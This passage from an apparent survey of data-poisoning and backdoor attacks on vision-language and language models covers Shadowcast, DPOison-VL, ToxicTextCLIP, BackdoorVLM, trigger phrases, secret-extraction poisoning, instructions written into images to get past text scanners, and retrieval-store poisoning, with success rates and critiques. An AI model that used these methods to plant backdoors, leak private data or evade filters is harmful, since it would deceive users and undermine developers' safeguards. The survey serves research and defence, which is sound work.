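the cosine similarity of the two. Training moves the parameters against $g_p$. If the gradients agree, each step that teaches the model to recognise Biden also weakens its preference for calling Trump by his own name. Jian and Yang then score each pair by its predicted effect on that preference and keep the best ones.

Li and colleagues built TraceGuard on the argument that successful poison must push the parameters in a common direction. Jian and Yang optimise for that push without using a shared visible pattern in the pictures. The poisoned examples are still alike in that all their preferred answers name the same man.

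The clean training set contained 12,283 preference pairs, so a 2% poison rate means about 246 added pairs and a 5% rate means about 614. The table shows the success rates of DPOison-VL and simpler methods on Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen3-VL model tested.

| Method | Trump named as Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red traffic light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
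| Matching encodings, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Swapping the better and worse answers | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| DPOison-VL with randomly chosen pairs | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

The pixel changes worked about as well as false labels, though a reviewer could see the false labels. Most of the effect came from optimising the pixels, and selecting the best pairs added 6 to 7 points. Shadowcast's objective nearly failed. Jian and Yang suggest that preference training depends on finer distinctions than class labels do, but they ran the comparison themselves, and the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

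They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-1B and InternVL3.5-8B. Size gave no consistent protection, and the larger Qwen model was harder to attack on traffic lights but easier on cars. On Shadowcast's junk-food task, success rose with the poison rate, most clearly where it started low:

| Model | 2% poison | 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0% | 98.0% |
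| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.5% | 73.5% |

The attacker in these experiments can contribute preference pairs but cannot change anyone else's data or the images that people later show to the model. The attacker needs the starting model's full weights to compute the gradients, whereas Shadowcast needs only the encoder. The need for full weights limits the main results to models with public weights.

Jian and Yang call the changes imperceptible. The typical change was nearly 5 of the 8 permitted levels, and the poisoned images scored 0.87 to 0.90 on a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical. A language model checked that the pictures still showed the same things. These tests do not establish whether an attentive person would notice the changes, and the human raters in Xu and colleagues' study judged the model's answers, not the poisoned images.

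### Owners who poison their own pictures

People who do not want anyone to train on their images can also use the technique. Nightshade, which Shan, Ding and colleagues introduced in 2023, alters an artwork slightly so that a text-to-image generator trained on it learns the wrong subject for the words in its description. The artwork's description remains accurate, as in Shadowcast. The artist needs an openly available generator to compute the changes, but does not need access to the one that a company later trains.

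*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to private photographs. The threat is a malicious user who collects someone's pictures from social media, adds descriptions with the person's name, possessions and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. Anyone who then shows the model another photograph of that person can learn these details. This reverses the roles, because the photo owner poisons the images to stop the person who trains the model.

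The owner has no particular wrong answer in mind, so the altered photograph doesn't need to imitate a second concept. Let $z = \phi(E(x))$ be the encoding of photograph $x$ after it passes through the image encoder $E$ and the projection module $\phi$. The optimiser pushes the altered photograph's encoding away from $z$ and towards its opposite, $-z$, without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. The fine-tuned model then associates the person's name with an unusual region of the encoding space. A new, unaltered photograph falls outside that region, so the model doesn't recognise the person.

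Miao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with seven kinds of private photograph, such as pictures of couples, colleagues or pet owners, and ten people for each kind. For photographs of one person alone, the fine-tuned model revealed the identity at these rates:

| Share of photographs protected | General questions | Questions about identity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
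| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Protection works very well when every picture is protected, but leaving a few unprotected removes most of the benefit. When four in five photographs were protected, the model still revealed the identity at least half the time. An owner would have to protect every picture before posting it, and cannot protect those already online or posted by friends. The owner also has to know which VLM the malicious user will train, because the optimiser needs that model's encoder and projection module.

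### Compression, resizing and a change of encoder

A poisoner cannot control what happens to an image between publication and training. Websites compress uploads, and training programs resize and crop the images they download. Either step could erase changes of a few intensity levels per pixel.

JPEG compression and random resizing or cropping often do not stop these attacks. When Xu and colleagues saved all the training images as JPEGs, Shadowcast still worked on three of its four tasks, and it usually improved if the optimiser took compression into account. Random resizing and cropping did not stop it on any task. Jian and Yang's results depended more on the task. After random resizing or cropping, their attack made the model mistake Trump for Biden about 90% of the time at a 3% poison rate, and it did similarly well on traffic lights at 4%. JPEG compression left the Trump attack strong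 at moderate poison rates, made the traffic-light attack harder, and largely defeated the car-colour attack, even at higher rates. A developer might still use compression because it takes little computation, but these results give no reason to rely on it.

The owner of a protected photograph benefits if the poison survives processing. When every photograph was protected and the questions were general, the identity rate was 2.1% before any processing. It rose to 3.3% after resizing, 16.5% after mild JPEG compression, 24.4% after stronger compression and 32.4% after heavy blurring. Miao and colleagues had included random resizing and blurring in the optimisation, but not JPEG compression, so the JPEG figures better indicate how well the protection survives processing that an owner has not foreseen. They also found that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised whatever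 picture it saw, so some of the 32.4% may not be recognition. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean up altered pictures, raised the rate to 28.2%. Running it for longer lowered the rate to 22.3%, perhaps because it then damaged the faces too.

Changing the encoder weakens the poison more. Xu and colleagues made poisoned images with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's, and trained LLaVA on them. Attack success fell overall, but it still rose with the number of poisoned pairs, except in the junk-food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2. Miao and colleagues report good protection on two other VLMs, but they made new alterations for each one, so their result doesn't show whether the protection works when an owner guesses the wrong model.

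Jian and Yang's transfer test is the most informative, because they also trained each model on the same pairs with unaltered images. They made the poison on Qwen3-VL-2B and used it against the other three models:

| Model trained on the poison | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
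| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

With unaltered images, no rate exceeded 0.5%, so the pixel changes caused nearly all the effect. An attacker who does not know the model can therefore do some damage, but cannot expect the 98% rate that the same method reached on traffic lights when the attacker had the model's weights.

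## Experiments on making poisoned text and paired triggers

Websites compress and resize pictures, but a caption usually reaches the training program exactly as written. An attacker who poisons captions therefore doesn't need to protect the poison against processing. The difficulty is writing captions that look ordinary but teach the model the wrong association.

### Captions that read naturally

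In Carlini and Terzis's attack, the attacker searched the corpus for captions containing the target word and attached them to the chosen picture. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, argue that many such captions are weak poison because they also describe other things. One caption in their baseline attack reads "casual young girl leaning on an opened refrigerator". Its encoding is partly about a girl, so training moves the chosen picture only partly towards refrigerators. A caption that places the refrigerator in a kitchen, between dish cabinets, works better because kitchens and cabinets usually go with refrigerators. Its similarity score with the refrigerator class was 87.7, against 75.3 for the caption about the girl.

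To choose captions automatically, a program has to separate the background from the subject. It deletes words from a caption in every possible combination, up to a fixed number of words, and scores each remainder $S$:

$$S^* = \arg\max_S \left[\mathrm{sim}(E_T(S), E_I(x)) - \mathrm{sim}(E_T(S), Z)\right].$$

Here $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $x$ is the photograph that originally came with the caption. $Z$ is the average encoding of phrases such as "a photo of a refrigerator" and "a sculpture of a refrigerator". The first term is high if the remaining words still describe the photograph, and the second is low if they no longer suggest a refrigerator. The remaining words with the best score, $S^*$, are the background. The program then ranks the full captions by how close their backgrounds are to $Z$, so captions whose backgrounds mention a kitchen rank above those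 whose backgrounds mention a girl.

A 15-word caption has 1,940 possible shortened versions if the program may delete up to four words, and 22,818 if it may delete up to eight. Yao and colleagues tried limits of 4, 8 and 12 deleted words. Higher limits made the attacks more successful but took more computation.

An attack might need 30 captions for a class, but in a corpus of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer, so a second program writes new ones. It takes the encoding of a well-ranked caption, adds 0.3 times the encoding of the matching photograph, and uses a small language network to turn the result back into words. It then repeatedly picks the candidate that shares the fewest words with those already picked. The new captions join the pool, and the process repeats.

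The generated captions were more fluent than the originals. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. It was 755 for the original web captions and 409 for the generated ones, so a filter that discarded badly written captions would tend to discard clean ones first. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a caption matches its image. The attacker still attaches a sentence about a refrigerator to a photograph of something else, which makes this a dirty-label attack.

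### How often the captions worked

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models on a million pairs from each of two web datasets, CC3M and YFCC. The attacker did not know the model's design and prepared the captions with OpenAI's public CLIP, which has a different image encoder. For targeted poisoning, they chose 24 pictures, gave each a random wrong class and wrote 35 captions per picture. Each set of 35 made up 0.0035% of the corpus.

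The backdoors had triggers in the text. The attacker paired photographs of boats with captions about other things and added the trigger to each caption. The trigger was either a rare two-letter string or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." Because the captions had little else in common, the model learned to associate the trigger with boats. A search for pictures of a cat with the trigger added would then return boats. An ordinary user might type the sentence without the attacker supplying it. The two-letter version used 100 poisoned pairs, made from 20 photographs with five captions each.

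The table compares these captions with simpler ones. For targeted poisoning, the simpler captions came from mmPoison, an earlier text attack. For the backdoors, they were random training captions with the trigger added. The backdoor figures show how often a target image ranked first in a search. Without an attack, this happened 0.4% of the time.

| Attack | Dataset | Simpler captions | Selected and generated captions |
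|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | CC3M | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| Targeted poisoning | YFCC | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| Two-letter trigger | CC3M | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Two-letter trigger | YFCC | 50.5% | 70.6% |
| Sentence trigger | CC3M | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Sentence trigger | YFCC | 67.0% | 79.1% |

With 24 pictures, the rise from 62.5% to 95.8% means 23 successes instead of 15. The gain is large, but the test is too small to show how much each of the two programs contributed, since removing either one left 20 or 21 successes. The backdoor results show their separate effects more clearly. With the two-letter trigger on CC3M, selecting captions alone raised the rate from 72.1% to 81.3%, while writing new captions alone lowered it to 65.3%.

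These models were weak even before any attack, classifying 33.4% of test pictures correctly after training on CC3M and 11.0% after training on YFCC. Targeted poisoning lowered these figures to 32.2% and 9.0%. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 times as many pairs, so the attacks' success rates may not apply to a model trained on that much data. Three published defences made the attacks less successful but did not stop them.

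Better captions, written with Yao and colleagues' method, also helped an attack on images. A visible patch backdoor put the target first in 79.3% of searches, and in 85.7% when the poisoned pictures also had these captions. Yao and colleagues did not test a backdoor that needs one trigger in the picture and another in the text because they thought supplying both at once was impractical, but researchers who study VLMs have tested such pairs.

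### Five goals and twelve attacks

A VLM writes its own answers, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong match. *BackdoorVLM* tested five goals: making the model refuse every request, add the attacker's sentence to an otherwise correct answer, comply with harmful requests, call a car a banana, or describe the Mona Lisa regardless of which picture the user supplied.

The benchmark covers twelve attacks. Three use text triggers: a made-up word, several rare words, or a whole sentence. Four use image triggers, which can be a small patch of random noise, a cartoon blended faintly over the whole picture, a pattern of faint stripes, or a fixed picture that replaces the user's own. Four more combine a text trigger with an image trigger. The twelfth, Shadowcast, needs no trigger.

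The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a poison rate of about 1%. Training adjusted the language model and the projection module but left the image encoder unchanged. When the goal was refusal, the triggers succeeded at these rates:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Several rare words | 100.0% | 99.9% |
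| Sentence | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small noise patch | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Faint stripes | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Replacement picture | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Made-up word and noise patch | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The image triggers that worked changed most or all of the picture. The patch covered only 30 × 30 pixels and appeared in a different place each time. But the stripes also covered the whole picture, so area alone doesn't explain the difference.

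The patch and the stripes failed because 200 examples were too few. With a poison rate of 5%, or about 1,000 examples, the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.0% of the time and the stripes 98.8%. A benchmark that stopped at 1% would have given the false impression that LLaVA resists these triggers.

Text triggers were almost as reliable for three of the other goals, at 97.6% or more on both models. Replacing cars with bananas was harder. The made-up word succeeded in 73.0% of tests on LLaVA and 77.5% on Qwen, while the trigger sentence succeeded in 53.1% and 18.2%, respectively. For this goal, the model has to describe the actual scene and change one object in it, whereas a refusal is the same sentence every time.

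Some of the low success rates for image triggers do not reflect any effect of the trigger. The poisoned LLaVA complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, but the original model complied more often than the poisoned model did in either case.

The benchmark compares each poisoned model with the original model before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on only the clean examples would be a better comparison, because fine-tuning itself changes the scores. Qwen's captioning score rose from 37.6 to about 138, probably because the style of its captions changed, since the score depends on how closely the wording matches reference captions. The small drops in question answering may also come from fine-tuning rather than the poison.

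Other tests trained different parts of LLaVA, using the patch at a 5% poison rate. The refusal attack succeeded more than 99% of the time whether only the encoder, only the language model or the whole model was trained. For the Mona Lisa goal, the success rate was 85.6% with only the encoder trained, 45.7% with only the language model trained and 98.4% with the whole model trained. Freezing the encoder, as developers often do, therefore gives some protection against a goal that depends on the image, but none against a fixed refusal.

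### Why text outweighs the image

After training on paired triggers, the models mostly responded to the text and not the image. The researchers then repeated the training with extra examples that contained only one of the two triggers and had normal answers. These examples trained the models not to respond to either trigger alone. The table gives refusal rates for both kinds of training. The optimised pair is a string of letters and a patch, both designed to work well as triggers.

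| Model and trigger pair | Extra examples | Text trigger only | Image trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, made-up word and noise patch | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA, made-up word and noise patch | Yes | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, made-up word and noise patch | No | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, made-up word and noise patch | Yes | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| LLaVA, optimised pair | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
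| LLaVA, optimised pair | Yes | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |

Without the extra examples, the word and the patch always appear together, so the word alone predicts the refusal perfectly and checking for the patch adds nothing. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the preference for the word to VLMs' greater sensitivity to instructions in text. The models' design suggests a more specific reason. The word enters the language model directly and in the same form every time, while the patch varies in position and first passes through an encoder that training does not adjust. The model therefore learns the word first, and once it answers the poisoned examples correctly, training has little left to correct. Training for up to five epochs (passes through the data) did not make LLaVA use the patch.

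The extra examples show that a VLM can learn to require both triggers. Qwen did so with the noise patch, but LLaVA only with the optimised patch, which was always in the same corner. The strength of the image trigger therefore matters, and the benchmark mostly paired text with small patches that are weak at a 1% poison rate. None of the four pairs used the cartoon blended over the whole picture, which by itself worked 97.3% of the time on LLaVA, so the results do not show whether text would also outweigh a strong image trigger.

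If a dataset of paired-trigger attacks lacks these extra examples, its attacks may depend on the text alone, with the image patch having no effect. A detector that checks only the text could then catch every attack in a test without having learned anything about combinations of text and image.

### Why Shadowcast failed in the benchmark

Shadowcast scored 0% on both models in *BackdoorVLM*, although Xu and colleagues had reported high success on LLaVA-1.5. Both teams kept pixel changes to 8/255, but the rest of the set-up differed:

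| | Original experiments | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Trump to Biden, check-engine light to low-fuel light | Car to banana |
| Clean examples | 3,500 | 20,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 5 to 200 | 200 |
| Optimisation steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Success on LLaVA-1.5 | Over 95% and over 80%, from 50 poisoned examples | 0% |

Too little poisoned data is unlikely to be the cause. The benchmark used four times as many poisoned examples as the 50 that had sufficed for Xu and colleagues, and its poison rate of 1% was not far below their 1.4%. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the result to the choice of concepts, since Shadowcast was designed to substitute similar concepts. Photographs of two politicians in suits already have similar encodings, so small pixel changes can make one resemble the other to the encoder. The encoding of a banana photograph has to change much more to resemble that of a car.

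The clean data may also have weakened Shadowcast. For the car-to-banana goal, the researchers kept correctly labelled pictures of cars in the training set so that the model would say "banana" only when it saw a trigger. Shadowcast has no trigger and is meant to affect every picture of a car. If its training set included those correctly labelled pictures, they taught the model to recognise cars as cars, which is the opposite of what the poison was meant to teach. Halving the optimisation steps could have weakened the poison further.

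The 0% is therefore good evidence that Shadowcast does not make the model identify cars as bananas under these conditions, but it does not show that the attack fails in general. Finding the cause would require running the benchmark's set-up with two similar concepts, then changing the clean data and the number of steps separately.

### Counting poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need more poison as the training set of a text-only language model grows. Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a percentage, which suggests that attackers do. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

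The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

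The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 means noticeably damaged text, and the final rise was above 200 for every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet this didn't weaken the attack. This may be because larger models learn more from each example.

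Smaller experiments gave similar results. One backdoor made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

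The number of poisoned documents therefore describes an attacker's work better than their percentage of the training data, which can greatly overstate it. An earlier study of language models assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used here, over 600 times the 250 that were needed. The percentage still matters to the defender, because it determines how many clean items a filter discards for each poisoned one. If the documents in that model's corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and a filter with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would discard 13 million clean documents to catch 245 of the 250 poisoned ones.

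The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters most is weaker for image-caption training. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, the number mattered more than the percentage, though less clearly when there were few poisoned pairs. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the corpus at a fixed poison rate, success rose quickly and then levelled off, as expected if the number matters. *BackdoorVLM* always used 20,000 clean examples, so its results can't separate the effect of the number from that of the percentage. No one has yet repeated the 250-document experiment on VLMs of different sizes.

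The number 250 also comes from tests of one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complex behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers give a finished model. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor.

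### Poison that exposes other people's data

Poisoned text can also make a model reveal private information that the attacker has never seen. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, considered medical forms containing details such as a patient's Social Security number. The attacker knows the layout of the form but not the number. He contributes copies of the form with random numbers and puts a short string of tokens before each one. He chooses this string, using a similar model, so that ordinary training on the copies makes the random numbers less likely on the real form. Training on the real form makes the true number more likely, so the model gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

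Before poisoning, attackers could extract 1% to 7% of 100 chosen secrets from three VLMs. Afterwards the rate was 91% to 98%, and was highest on LLaVA-1.5. A secret counts as extracted if the model gives it a probability above 10%, so ten attempts would reveal it about two times in three. With a threshold of 50%, the rates were 83% to 90%. The attack used 100 poisoned examples for each secret, or 10,000 in a training set of about 200,000. This poison rate of about 5% does not exceed the highest rate in *BackdoorVLM*, but the number of poisoned examples is about ten times as large.

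Adding more poisoned examples did not always make the attack more effective. In a test on a small text-only model, 50 examples had little effect on the probability of the secret number and 100 raised it to 0.44, but 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100. This attack depends on a balance between the true number and its alternatives, and too many random numbers upset that balance.

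## Experiments on inputs poisoned at the time of use

Use-time poisoning attacks a trained model through its inputs. An attacker can write words into a picture, change its pixels too slightly for people to notice, or add false items to a collection the system retrieves from. In the experiments below, the attacker tries to make the model give a wrong answer.

### Words written into a picture

A VLM that can read text in an image may also follow instructions written there. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested this with a photograph of a tiger overlaid with a clearly legible instruction either to greet the user or to describe a cat. Every model could report the text when asked, but the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters followed neither instruction. LLaVA-72B and Qwen-VL-Max followed only the instruction to greet the user, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed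 both.

Zhu attributes the difference to larger models being better at following instructions. If so, models become easier to attack this way as they improve at following instructions. But the evidence for a trend is weak, because it comes from a single example, a tiger, and most of the models differed in more than size.

The main experiment used LLaVA-NeXT-72B and 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to choose the breed from four options, and it was right 91.0% of the time without an attack. Zhu then wrote an instruction into each photograph to name a specific wrong breed. The letters were faint because no pixel value could change by more than a fixed limit. For comparison, Zhu also ran gradient-based attacks, which optimised the pixels under the same limit without writing any words. The table gives the best result for each method.

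| Limit on each pixel value | Words: attacker's breed | Words: any wrong breed | Optimised pixels: attacker's breed | Optimised pixels: any wrong breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 41.2% | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 11.8% | 32.6% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 77.0% | 12.6% | 46.2% |

Without an attack, the model was wrong 9.0% of the time, so by chance it would name the breed the attacker wanted in about 3% of cases. When the words caused an error, the model nearly always named that breed. The optimised pixels also caused many errors, but rarely the intended one.

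The comparison is not quite even. Computing gradients through a 72-billion-parameter model takes a great deal of hardware, so Zhu optimised the pixels on a LLaVA model a tenth of the size, or on the image encoder that the two models share. The best pixel results also come from a version that changes the picture after the system has resized and divided it, which an attacker who only supplies a picture cannot do. When the changes had to go into the original picture, the model named the attacker's breed at most 5.4% of the time. Words therefore beat the pixel attacks that Zhu could run, but an attack optimised on the full model might have done better. The figures for words are also inflated, because Zhu chose the best font size after seeing the results.

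A scanner that checks only the text channel misses the written instruction, which arrives as pixels. If a user uploads the photograph and asks which breed it shows, the scanner receives only that harmless question. A defender could run text recognition on every picture and scan the output. That should catch bold print, but it may miss faint letters that the VLM can read. It would also pick up labels and road signs, and the scanner would have to distinguish which of them are instructions.

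Another option is to have a model caption each picture and then scan the caption. Liang and colleagues tried this on 180 of the edited pictures from their retrieval attack, such as the rooster with an altered foot. They checked the captions for planted instructions and then for false claims, and blocked 41 of the 180. That result would be unimpressive if the check also blocked a fifth of unedited pictures. The same check blocked every item made with PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that puts its instructions in the text beside the picture. An image-forgery detector blocked only 7 of the 180 edited pictures.

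### Pixel changes too small to notice

In a pixel attack, the picture contains no words and looks ordinary, but its encoding resembles that of a different picture. Shadowcast uses the same technique to poison training data. At the time of use, the attacker only has to get the model to process the altered picture.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs and gave the attacker full access to the image encoder $E$. In a targeted attack, the altered picture $x'$ should make the model describe some other picture $x_t$. In an untargeted attack, any description that no longer fits the original picture $x$ will do. The two objectives are

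$$\min_{x'} \|E(x') - E(x_t)\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x'} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2,$$

both subject to a limit on the change in each pixel value. The researchers took 1,000 photographs and paired each with another at random, so a typical task was to make a dog in a meadow pass for a bedside lamp. Each VLM described the altered pictures in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether two descriptions had the same meaning. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limits were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

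| Model | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.20 | Untargeted, limit 0.05 | Untargeted, limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Untargeted attacks are easier because almost any large change to the original encoding spoils the description, while a targeted attack has to move the encoding into one particular region. Phi-3.5-Vision resisted nearly all the targeted attacks but hardly any of the untargeted ones. Reporting only one kind of attack in a defence test could therefore make the same model look either safe or vulnerable.

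The untargeted figures probably overstate the danger. The judge counted a changed action as a different description, even if the model still named the right animal, and Zini and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same size. They also allow large changes to the images. A limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 of the 255 intensity levels, and 0.20 allows 51, over six times the limit in Shadowcast. Their example of a hardly visible change, in which Granite-Vision describes a tank as an ambulance, uses the lowest limit.

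The attack takes little compute because the optimiser works only on the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of these models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, one picture took about 100 seconds. Optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and still failed.

A defender who looks at the picture sees nothing odd, and the attacked model's caption will describe the false content. The defender could also caption the picture using a second model with a different encoder, and investigate if the descriptions differ. This only works if the picture doesn't fool the second encoder too.

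### Pixel attacks on models with hidden weights

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights has to optimise the picture on open models and hope that it also works on the target. Zini and colleagues left this kind of transfer to future work, and in Zhu's tests the transferred effect was weak even though the two LLaVA models shared an encoder. Other researchers design altered pictures specifically to transfer between models.

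In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that earlier targeted attacks of this kind had limited success against advanced closed models, partly because they mostly matched the encoding of the target picture as a whole and neglected its details. Their method matches both, on several open encoders at once, so that the changes to the picture depend less on any one encoder. The attacker doesn't need access to the closed models' parameters or gradients. They report that the method consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models. In their examples, commercial models describe the attacker's target when asked about a picture that still looks like the original.

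*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows answers that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave through their normal browser pages. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. The changes can therefore survive whatever processing a product applies to an upload, but there are too few examples to show how often they do.

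Transfer also depends on the target model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and its caption, then asked VLMs whether the two matched. The best of four methods succeeded 69% and 71% of the time on two Qwen models and 94% on LLaVA-Mistral. But the least effective method also reached 90% on LLaVA-Mistral, compared with about 50% on the Qwen models, so much of the 94% may come from LLaVA-Mistral's tendency to answer "no". Among closed models, the GPT-5 series resisted the attacks better than GPT-4.1.

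Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes a pixel attack less reliable but does not prevent it. Transfer between models also weakens the defence of asking a second model, because the pictures that transfer best are the most likely to fool both.

### False items in a retrieval store

In a retrieval attack, the model reads a planted item as evidence for its answer. The item can be a picture, a text or a pair of the two, and it need not contain any instruction. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, state two conditions that it has to meet. Let $Q$ be the user's question, including any picture, $P$ the planted item, $A$ the attacker's answer and $f$ the retriever's encoder. The conditions are

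$$\mathrm{sim}(f(Q), f(P)) > \mathrm{sim}(f(Q), f(D)) \quad \text{for every clean item } D,$$

$$\mathrm{VLM}(Q, P) = A.$$

The retriever must rank the planted item above the clean ones, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The ranking condition is stricter than necessary if the system retrieves several items, because the planted one only has to be among them.

Liu and colleagues planted five image-text pairs for each of 50 questions in a store of 481,782 pairs, and the system retrieved three pairs per question. Their attacker knows each question in advance, including its picture. In one version of the attack, the planted pairs combine the user's own picture with mismatched text that supports the attacker's false answer. The retriever returned only planted pairs, and eight VLMs gave the false answer 98% of the time on average. In the other version, the picture matches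 the false text, and small pixel changes bring the pair's encoding close to the question's. This version succeeded 90% of the time, but it requires full knowledge of the retriever. Its default limit on pixel changes was 32/255, and lowering the limit to 8/255 cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 94% to 74%.

These rates depend heavily on the attacker knowing the question. When Liu and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the pictures, the mismatched attack still worked 95% of the time on the same store, and the matching attack worked 74% of the time. Real users would also bring different photographs of the same building or animal, which this test did not cover.

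Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the questions. They attacked systems that search a store of past medical images and reports for those similar to a new image, and planted 40 items, less than 1% of the store. Chest X-rays look much alike, and their encodings form clusters. The researchers altered one image per cluster so that its encoding lay near the centre, close to those of many possible queries, and paired it with a report containing a plausible error, such as the wrong severity.

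On one set of chest X-rays, a planted item ranked first for 32.56% of queries and in the top five for 75.87%. Over all tasks and models, performance fell by 8.78% on average when the system retrieved one item. The average is small partly because the system retrieved no planted item for most queries. On true-or-false questions about another X-ray set, GPT-5 scored 73% with a clean store, on a scale where guessing scores 0%. It scored 63% with the planted items and a CLIP retriever, and 50% on the questions for which a planted item ranked first.

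The three retrieval studies differ so much in what the attacker knows that their success rates do not rank the attacks:

| Study | Planted items | Attacker knows the question | Planted item retrieved | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, mismatched pairs | 5 per question among 481,782 | Yes | 100% | Attacker's answer in 98% |
| Liu and colleagues, matching pairs | 5 per question among 481,782 | Yes | 97% | Attacker's answer in 90% |
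| Liang and colleagues | 1 per question among 30,000 | Text only | 57% to 88% | Attacker's answer in 40% to 65% |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 in all, under 1% of the store | No | 33% ranked first | Performance 8.78% lower |

Removing either half of an attack shows that both conditions matter. The attack did less damage when Yang and colleagues kept the false reports but left the pictures unaltered, or kept the altered pictures but restored the true reports. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) found the same for general questions. False captions paired with blank pictures were never retrieved, whereas altering both captions and pictures gave a retrieval rate of 88.8%.

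Being able to answer a question correctly without a retrieved picture only partly protects a model from an edited one. Liang and colleagues first asked six VLMs their questions without any retrieved picture. When a model had answered correctly, showing it the edited picture changed its answer to the attacker's in 62.4% of cases. Across all questions, edits to colour succeeded most often (86.9%) and edits to the layout of a scene least often (53.9%). Retrieving three pictures instead of one lowered the overall success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

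### Looking for planted items in the store

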